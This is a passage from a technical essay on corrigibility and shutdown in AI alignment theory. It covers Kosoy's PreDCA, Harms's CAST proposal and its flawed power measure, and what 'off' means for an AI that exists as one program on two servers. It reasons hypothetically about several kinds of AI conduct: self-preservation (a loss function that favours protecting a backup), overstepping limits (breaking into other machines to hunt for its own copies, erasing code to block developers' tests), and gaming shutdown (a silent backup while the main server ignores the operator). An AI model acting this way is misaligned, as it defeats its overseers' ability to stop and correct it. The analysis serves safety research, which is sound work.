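If nobody can correct the AI's goals later, whatever it infers at the start could shape the world permanently. Soto read Kosoy as believing that some *lock-in* is inevitable and that the best one can do is to choose it well. He thought PreDCA would leave "an indelible fingerprint on the future", though he didn't expect the AI to impose one person's tastes forever, because the user would presumably want to leave many decisions to future generations.

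He worried that the AI would copy a messy collection of human behaviour, full of systematic biases, rather than a small set of values that people understand and agree on, such as keeping everybody alive. Even a very good theory of preferences might confuse values that almost everyone shares with quirks of a particular civilisation, and some of those quirks could have awful consequences.

Kosoy replied that she doesn't think lock-in is a meaningful concern. Soto took her to mean that she wants to satisfy her current preferences, which may include humanity's long-term flourishing, and doesn't care about some potential independent of them. He agreed but said that most people in the effective altruism movement wouldn't. Kosoy answered that most of them are confused about ethics.

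The reply answers one version of the worry. If the operator wants future people to be free to make their own decisions, an AI that has understood her will protect that freedom, and if nobody wants it, it is hard to say who is harmed by its absence. But Soto also worried that the AI might get her preferences wrong. Somebody who cares only about her present preferences has just as much reason to want a way to correct an AI that has misread them.

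### Correctability as the goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2024 that being correctable should be the AI's only ultimate goal, a strategy he called Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST). *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) applies the strategy to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. The model's overriding objective would be to empower designated human "principals" to guide, correct and control it.

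Harms's overview, *0. CAST*, argues against training an AI to be corrigible as one of many desirable properties. An AI whose only goal was corrigibility could still put up a building, but only because its principal had asked for it. An AI that also cared about the building for its own sake would have a reason to resist anyone who stopped the work. Harms thinks that attempts to combine some other goal with obedience to a shutdown button, as in Soares and colleagues' work, fail for this reason. He compares assembling corrigibility from such pieces to growing an animal's organs separately and then stitching them together.

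One commenter thought that CAST amounted to doing what the principal wants at all times. Harms disagreed, and his example shows how far CAST is from PreDCA. On Monday, he wants his Tuesday self to want to exercise, but he doesn't trust the AI to rearrange his neurons. An AI that acts on his wishes might conclude that his distrust is unjustified and change him anyway, while a corrigible AI follows his instructions. Harms also asked whether an AI that pursues its principal's wishes should act on what the principal writes in a diary or on desires it reads directly from the principal's brain. If such an AI is confident that it knows better than the principal, it won't shut down when told to, which brings back the problem of fully updated deference.

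### Measuring the principal's power

Harms tried to express this in mathematics by measuring how much the principal's actions, as opposed to her values, determine what happens. In a given environment $x$, her power is

$$\mathrm{power}(x) = E_{v,\,v' \sim Q}\big[\,v(d) - v(d')\,\big].$$

$Q$ is a fixed distribution over possible values that favours simple ones, and $v$ and $v'$ are two sets of values drawn from it. $d$ is the outcome if the overseer acts as someone with values $v$ would, and $d'$ is the outcome if she acts on $v'$. In both cases, the values that the AI might detect in her by means other than her actions are $v'$. So to make $d$ good by the standard of $v$, the AI has to respond to what she does rather than to what it can work out about her in other ways.

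Harms gives the example of a queen, Alice, who rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. If her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each other dish 15% of the time, the expected value of her meal is 44.5. If she ordered according to random values instead, her meals would average about 13.3 on her actual ratings. Her power over her diet is the difference, about 31. With servants who always bring what she ordered, it rises to about 57. Harms then imagines servants who read her body language and always bring her favourite, whatever she orders, which gives her better meals than before but reduces her power to zero.

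An ideal PreDCA agent acts on the goals it infers its user has, like a servant who reads body language. It therefore serves those goals better than an agent that merely carries out her orders, but her orders influence it only as evidence of what her goals are.

To discourage brainwashing, Harms multiplied the AI's effect on the principal's power by a measure of how similar her values remain to what they would have been if the AI had done nothing:

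$$\mathrm{corrigibility}(\pi) = \mathrm{empowerment}(\pi) \times \mathrm{sim}\big(P(V \mid \pi),\, P(V \mid \pi_0)\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the AI's policy, $\pi_0$ is the policy of doing nothing, and *empowerment* is the difference in the principal's expected power between the two policies.

This seemed to give the right behaviour in a simple shutdown problem, in which the AI acts, the principal gives an order, and the AI acts again. Even if the AI is almost certain that she will want it off, it doesn't shut down before she gives the order, because it would then be unable to carry out any other order she might give. It helps her express herself, waits, and shuts down when she tells it to.

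Adding more time steps caused two problems. If every moment of the principal's life counts equally, the AI might refuse to shut down now, because that would deprive her later selves of an obedient servant. An order she gave at the start might also bind the AI forever, however often she took it back. Harms tentatively proposed giving most of the weight to the present. A CAST agent would serve the principal as she is when she gives the order, unlike PreDCA, which serves the operator as she was before the AI existed.

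### The objections to CAST, including Harms's own

The measure of value change was also too crude. It would discourage the AI from teaching philosophy to the principal, since that might change her values, and could even stop it from protecting her against manipulation by others. One reader had hoped that corrigibility would avoid the need to understand human values, and was disappointed that the proposal depended on recognising when the AI was manipulating them. Harms conceded that the AI would have to develop at least a rough understanding of values, but still thought its designers wouldn't need one in advance.

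He suggested comparing the principal's values with what they would be if the AI froze for a minute, rather than if it never acted at all. The AI could then build her a fortress against propagandists if she asked, because a minute's pause would make little difference to her values. But distinguishing manipulation from honest persuasion remains difficult, and Harms regards it as the hardest part of understanding corrigibility.

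He later found a much worse problem. An AI maximising his measure of power would have an incentive to ruin the universe, because the measure subtracts a second term in which the principal's actions always match her values. They match because she both has the values $v'$ and acts on them. The AI can compare her actions with what it knows of her values, so it can increase the difference between the terms by making the world terrible whenever the two match and obeying her only when they don't.

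In an example that is not from Harms, suppose the principal is equally likely to prefer a stone building or a concrete one. She rates her preferred building at 10, the other at 0, and a heap of rubble at −100.

| The AI's policy | $v$ and $v'$ the same | $v$ and $v'$ different | Average power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always build what she orders | $10 - 10 = 0$ | $10 - 0 = 10$ | 5 |
| Rubble if her order matches her values, otherwise obey | $-100 - (-100) = 0$ | $10 - (-100) = 110$ | 55 |

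The second policy scores eleven times as high. In real life, people's orders usually match their values, so the AI would nearly always produce rubble.

Deleting the negative term fixes this example, since the first policy then scores 10 and the second −45. Harms considered that repair but worried that, if an order were ambiguous, the AI might do whatever most simple values recommend, such as accumulating power until the ambiguity was resolved. He thought it best to discard the formalism except as a cautionary tale. He had warned from the start that it was certainly wrong somehow, but neither he nor his readers noticed this flaw for about a year.

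He also became less confident that developers could reach corrigibility gradually, with a nearly corrigible AI helping people find and fix its remaining faults. A small improvement in corrigibility might require a completely different kind of mind. And without a good theory of how minds work, developers might remove the signs of a problem without fixing the problem itself. One reader replied that this is an objection to current methods of training and verifying AI, not to CAST.

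Harms still considers corrigibility the least hopeless target for building a powerful AI, though he thinks it would almost certainly be wiser to wait. He favors it mainly because people may be able to recover if an AI is only nearly corrigible, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values could be catastrophic. There is little evidence either way. Wilbin, introducing an interview with Harms recorded in October 2025, says Harms had observed that essentially no empirical work had followed: no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing the idea in practice.

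CAST would handle the operator's change of mind better than PreDCA, if anyone could specify it correctly. Under CAST, the AI would stop because she had told it to, whatever she wanted a year earlier. Duress is harder to handle, because an order she gives at gunpoint reflects the gunman's values. The AI would have to recognise this without using it as an excuse to ignore orders it thinks unwise.

CAST also needs somebody to designate the principal. A causal test like Kosoy's might identify her, and the AI would then empower her instead of acting on her inferred goals. But if the test picked out the intruder who started the AI, a perfectly corrigible system would stop, restart and change its plans whenever he told it to, and it would help him keep the operator away from the controls.

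## What shutdown means for an AI that is one program in the world

"Off" is easy to define for a Cartesian agent, because it interacts with the world through a single channel and shutting it down closes that channel. An AI that models itself as a program in the physical world has no such channel. Suppose the operator types "shut down" at 15:00, when the AI's program is running on a server in the site office and a backup is running on a second server at head office. Even if the AI wants to obey, it needs to know what state of the world would count as obeying.

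There are at least three candidates:

- *Silence*: the program continues to run but outputs nothing, so the cranes stay still.
- *Absence*: the program runs nowhere.
- *No successors*: neither the program nor anything that carries on its work runs anywhere.

Kosoy hasn't analysed shutdown in these terms. The framework's definitions and theorems are hers and Appel's, but the backup example, the numbers and the conclusions about shutdown are inferences from them, except where the text names a source.

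### Running has no tense

In infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), a physical state covers the whole history of the universe, so a program that ran this morning still counts as running. An AI that has been running for months when it receives a shutdown command therefore can't make its program literally absent from that history. The designers have to define absence by the program's inputs, for example by requiring that the program never runs on an input later than the command.

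The program's input is its history, meaning everything it has seen and done. If the backup lost its connection at 14:59, its history doesn't contain the command, so a rule against running on histories that include the command wouldn't stop it from running.

A pause, however, makes no difference. Filan asked whether sleep or general anaesthesia would break the continuity of an agent's memories. Kosoy replied that it wouldn't, as long as the sequence of actions and observations resumed where it had stopped. If someone cuts the power to both servers on Friday and restores it on Monday with the memory intact, the AI's history goes straight from Friday's last input to Monday's first. Even an AI that cared only about being run would lose nothing if it was sure it would be restarted. But people often stop a machine in order to change it, and Kosoy says modifying an agent can be viewed as a special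 case of destroying it.

### Silence and absence in the original framework

The original IBP's monotonicity principle rules out wanting a program not to run, so it might seem that designers could give the AI the goal of producing no output, but not the goal of not running.

The part about absence is correct. In the earlier notation, where a smaller set $\alpha$ of open assignments means that more programs are running, Kosoy and Appel prove that, under the beliefs the original bridge transform produces, any loss function $L$ has the same expected value as

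$$L^{\max}(\gamma, \alpha) = \max_{\gamma \in \alpha' \subseteq \alpha} L(\gamma, \alpha').$$

The maximum covers every way that more programs might be running than the AI has noticed. If the designers set a loss of 1 when the AI's program runs after the command and 0 when it doesn't, $L^{\max}$ is 1 in both cases, so the AI gains nothing by switching off either server.

The part about silence is only half right. Suppose the designers penalise the AI for running and outputting anything after the command. This also penalises a program for running, so it breaks the principle, but $L^{\max}$ only partly cancels it. Under $L^{\max}$, the penalty applies to whatever the program *would* output after the command, whether or not anything runs it. An AI could avoid this penalty by adopting a policy of outputting nothing after a shutdown command. The policy would cover both servers, since they run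 the same program. The penalty itself would give the AI no reason to cause or prevent the command.

However, this works only if choosing a policy fixes the AI's output on every possible input. Kosoy told Filan that an agent which reasons this way could never learn. It couldn't trust its memories, because somebody might have just started a simulation of it with false ones. In her preferred version, the AI takes responsibility for an output only if the world has also run the AI on every earlier stage of the history leading to that output. It treats any other output as outside its control.

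With that change, the AI can no longer avoid the penalty. Under the original framework, it can't rule out that somebody is running its program from the middle of an invented history in which the command came hours ago. It also doesn't regard the output of such a run as its own choice, so it has to assume that the run outputs something, and the penalty applies whatever the AI does.

The designers could instead set the loss to 0 if the program runs after a shutdown command and outputs nothing, and to 1 otherwise. This loss obeys the principle, and the AI can act on it, but it gives the AI a reason to bring about a shutdown command. One silent run is also enough to bring the loss to 0, so the AI could send the backup a shutdown command and have it stay silent while the main server ignores the operator and keeps the cranes moving. Kosoy's debaters, who run themselves on the input "I won the debate",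 exploit their goal in much the same way.

Another option is to reward the running of some other program that should run only if the AI is off. For example, the loss could fall if the operator's program runs with the sight of two switched-off servers as its input. But an IBP agent treats a simulated run of a program the same as a real one, so the AI could leave both servers on and use one to simulate the operator seeing both switched off.

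### Absence in the revised framework

Kosoy's conservative bridge transform removes the monotonicity principle, so a hypothesis can imply that neither server runs the AI after 15:00, and the AI can prefer that outcome. The original penalties for running, or for running and outputting something, also work without changes.

But an AI that pursues its own absence as an end in itself might do more than the operator intended. The goal applies to all times, so a run next year is as bad as one this afternoon. Suppose the developers plan to run the old program on some new inputs to find out why the AI let a load swing over people. The AI would have a reason to prevent this test by erasing its code from both servers before it stops, and perhaps also by making sure that nobody could ever write it again. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to preserve its programmers' ability to correct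 it, which this goal could undermine.

In Kosoy's rough description, the revised framework also requires that if one program's output determines whether another runs, the first must run too. An AI that decides whether the backup stays on must therefore be running when it decides. The designers would have to exempt that run from the penalty and specify when the exemption ends. If the AI also has to check that the backup has stopped, the exemption must last longer, and at least one copy stays active during the check.

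### One program on two servers

Absence still has a meaning if, as Kosoy holds, the number of copies is undefined, because absence requires only a distinction between none and some. But this view does create a problem for partial shutdowns.

Suppose the backup is a mirror that receives the same inputs as the main server. If the operator switches off only one of them, the other still runs the same program on the same inputs, so nothing changes about which programs run or what they output. A loss function that depends only on those facts can't express a preference for shutting down the main server and keeping the mirror. Its value changes only when both servers are off.

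If the backup instead has its own camera at head office, the two servers run the program on different histories. Whether the program runs on one history is then a separate fact from whether it runs on the other, so the AI could be given a reason to stop one run and not the other. An order to shut down the main server would therefore matter to the AI in this case but not in the previous one, although the operator would see a server turn off in both.

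### Looking for the last copy

Kosoy thinks that even under the revised framework, an agent can't confidently learn that a program isn't running. This limits the frequentist guarantees one can expect, which are guarantees that hold whichever hypothesis is true.

The AI can learn that the backup is running just by seeing something that depends on the backup's output, such as a correct answer to a new question. If no answer arrives, the backup may have stopped, but it may also have lost its connection or be affecting something the AI can't observe. The AI may still believe the backup is off. If its hypothesis contains nothing about head office, the conservative transform will make it certain that nothing is running there. But this confidence comes from the hypothesis, and no observation has confirmed it.

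Suppose the AI has switched off the backup, but there is a 10% chance that somebody made another copy and forgot it. The copy is equally likely to be on a machine the AI can inspect or on one it can't, and each search of the accessible machines has a 90% chance of finding a copy if one is there. Finding a copy would make the AI certain that one remains. If the first search finds nothing, the chance that a copy remains falls to 5.8%. Further searches can't reduce it below about 5.3%, because the copy could be on a machine the AI can't inspect.

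If the AI is ordered to *ensure* that no copy of it remains, and a remaining copy carries a loss of 100, it should accept a loss of up to about 5.3 to gain access to the other machines. So even an AI whose goal is to be shut down could have a reason to break into other people's computers to look for copies of itself. The operator could instead order it only to stop the program on these two servers. But the AI's loss function in IBP refers to programs, so the designers would need a rule for identifying "these two servers" under every hypothesis, which would bring back the bridge rules that physicalism was supposed to remove.

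### What counts as a successor

A trivial edit to the AI's code would not satisfy absence. Suppose the AI changes the greeting at the top of its daily report and restarts the backup with the edited code. The backup is now running a different program, but anyone could recover the old program's outputs by changing the greeting back. The world therefore still contains information about those outputs, so the bridge transform would count the old program as running too.

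If the AI instead writes a new planner that pursues the same goal by better methods, the planner's decisions needn't reveal what the old program would have done. The old program is then absent, but the new planner could resume its work the same day. To rule this out, the designers need a definition of a successor, and the obvious ways to build one from Kosoy's tools don't work well.

They could reverse her definition of a precursor and count every agent that the AI could have prevented from existing. This would include the new planner, but also any child born nearby whose birth the AI could have prevented. An AI ordered to ensure that no successor runs would then be extremely dangerous.

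They could instead use the agency score to find agents with the same goal as the AI. But an AI built on PreDCA pursues the operator's goal, so the operator would count as its successor. This test might also miss the crane software in the earlier example from Soares and colleagues, which keeps running after the main program stops. That software might have a much simpler goal, or none that the score would detect.

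Requiring both conditions would exclude the operator, because she existed before the AI, but it could still miss the crane software. A cruder solution would be to list everything the AI has started and give each item its own switch. That would cover the crane software, but only if the AI kept the list honestly.

### Universes without a copy of the AI

Kosoy told Filan that if a world doesn't contain the agent, the agent can more or less "safely ignore it". These are worlds in which the agent never runs, so its choices affect nothing. A world in which the AI runs all morning and stops at 15:00 does contain it, so Kosoy's point gives the AI no reason to disregard the consequences of its own shutdown.

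Kosoy's more recent criterion for learning makes this more precise. It limits the AI's *regret*, which is how much worse it does than the best policy available to it. Leaving out an adjustment for randomised choices, the AI's overall policy $\mu$ has to satisfy

$$\sum_{\tau<N} L_\tau(\mu) \;\leq\; \sum_{\tau<N}\Big(\min_{\pi} L_\tau(\pi) + P(E_\tau)\,\epsilon\Big).$$

Here $\tau$ measures how much computation the AI has used in training. $L_\tau(\pi)$ is the AI's expected loss if it follows $\mu$ until that stage and $\pi$ at that stage. $E_\tau$ is the set of universes containing at least one copy of the AI that has followed $\mu$ up to that stage, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed regret, which should vanish as $N$ grows.

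The factor $P(E_\tau)$ lowers the allowed regret when the AI probably doesn't exist. Suppose a copy has only a 1% chance of existing. Without the factor, that copy could do $100\epsilon$ worse than the best policy and still meet the limit, because its regret would average $\epsilon$ over all universes. With the factor, it has to perform about as well as a copy that was certain to exist. Kosoy describes this as requiring low regret even conditional on the agent existing.

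This doesn't seem to bias the AI for or against its own continuation. Universes with no copy of the AI contribute no regret, because every policy leads to the same loss there, but that loss still counts when an existing copy decides whether to stop. The criterion favours whichever option has the lower expected loss, such as stopping if that leads to 0.2 and continuing leads to 0.3.

The criterion assumes that the loss doesn't depend on the outputs of programs nobody is running. Kosoy notes that otherwise the choice of policy would matter even if the agent didn't exist, and the factor would have to be removed or changed. The penalty for what the AI *would* output after a shutdown command depends on such outputs, so it doesn't fit her criterion as it stands. The criterion also ignores the side effects of the AI's own simulations, including their direct contribution to the loss. An AI that simulated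 itself while planning its shutdown would not count those runs against the goal of absence.

Any bias towards survival would therefore have to come from the loss function. Kosoy and Appel define one for a selfish agent, which cares only about its own experiences, and it is strongly biased towards survival. If a copy's history ends early, the loss function scores the missing part as if it had gone as badly as possible. If there are several copies, the one that does best determines the loss.

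For example, suppose the loss is the number of wasted hours in an eight-hour day. If the operator stops both servers after three productive hours, the other five are wasted and the loss is 5. If the backup continues with inputs of its own and wastes only one hour, the loss is 1, whatever happens to the main server. This AI would not resist losing the main server, but it would have a strong reason to protect the backup.

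PreDCA infers its loss function from the operator, who may never have considered whether "off" means a server that produces no output, a server without the AI's program, or a ban on replacements. The program that PreDCA identifies as the operator might still determine how she would answer if someone explained the difference, but the AI would have to work out that answer, or ask her, before it shut down.
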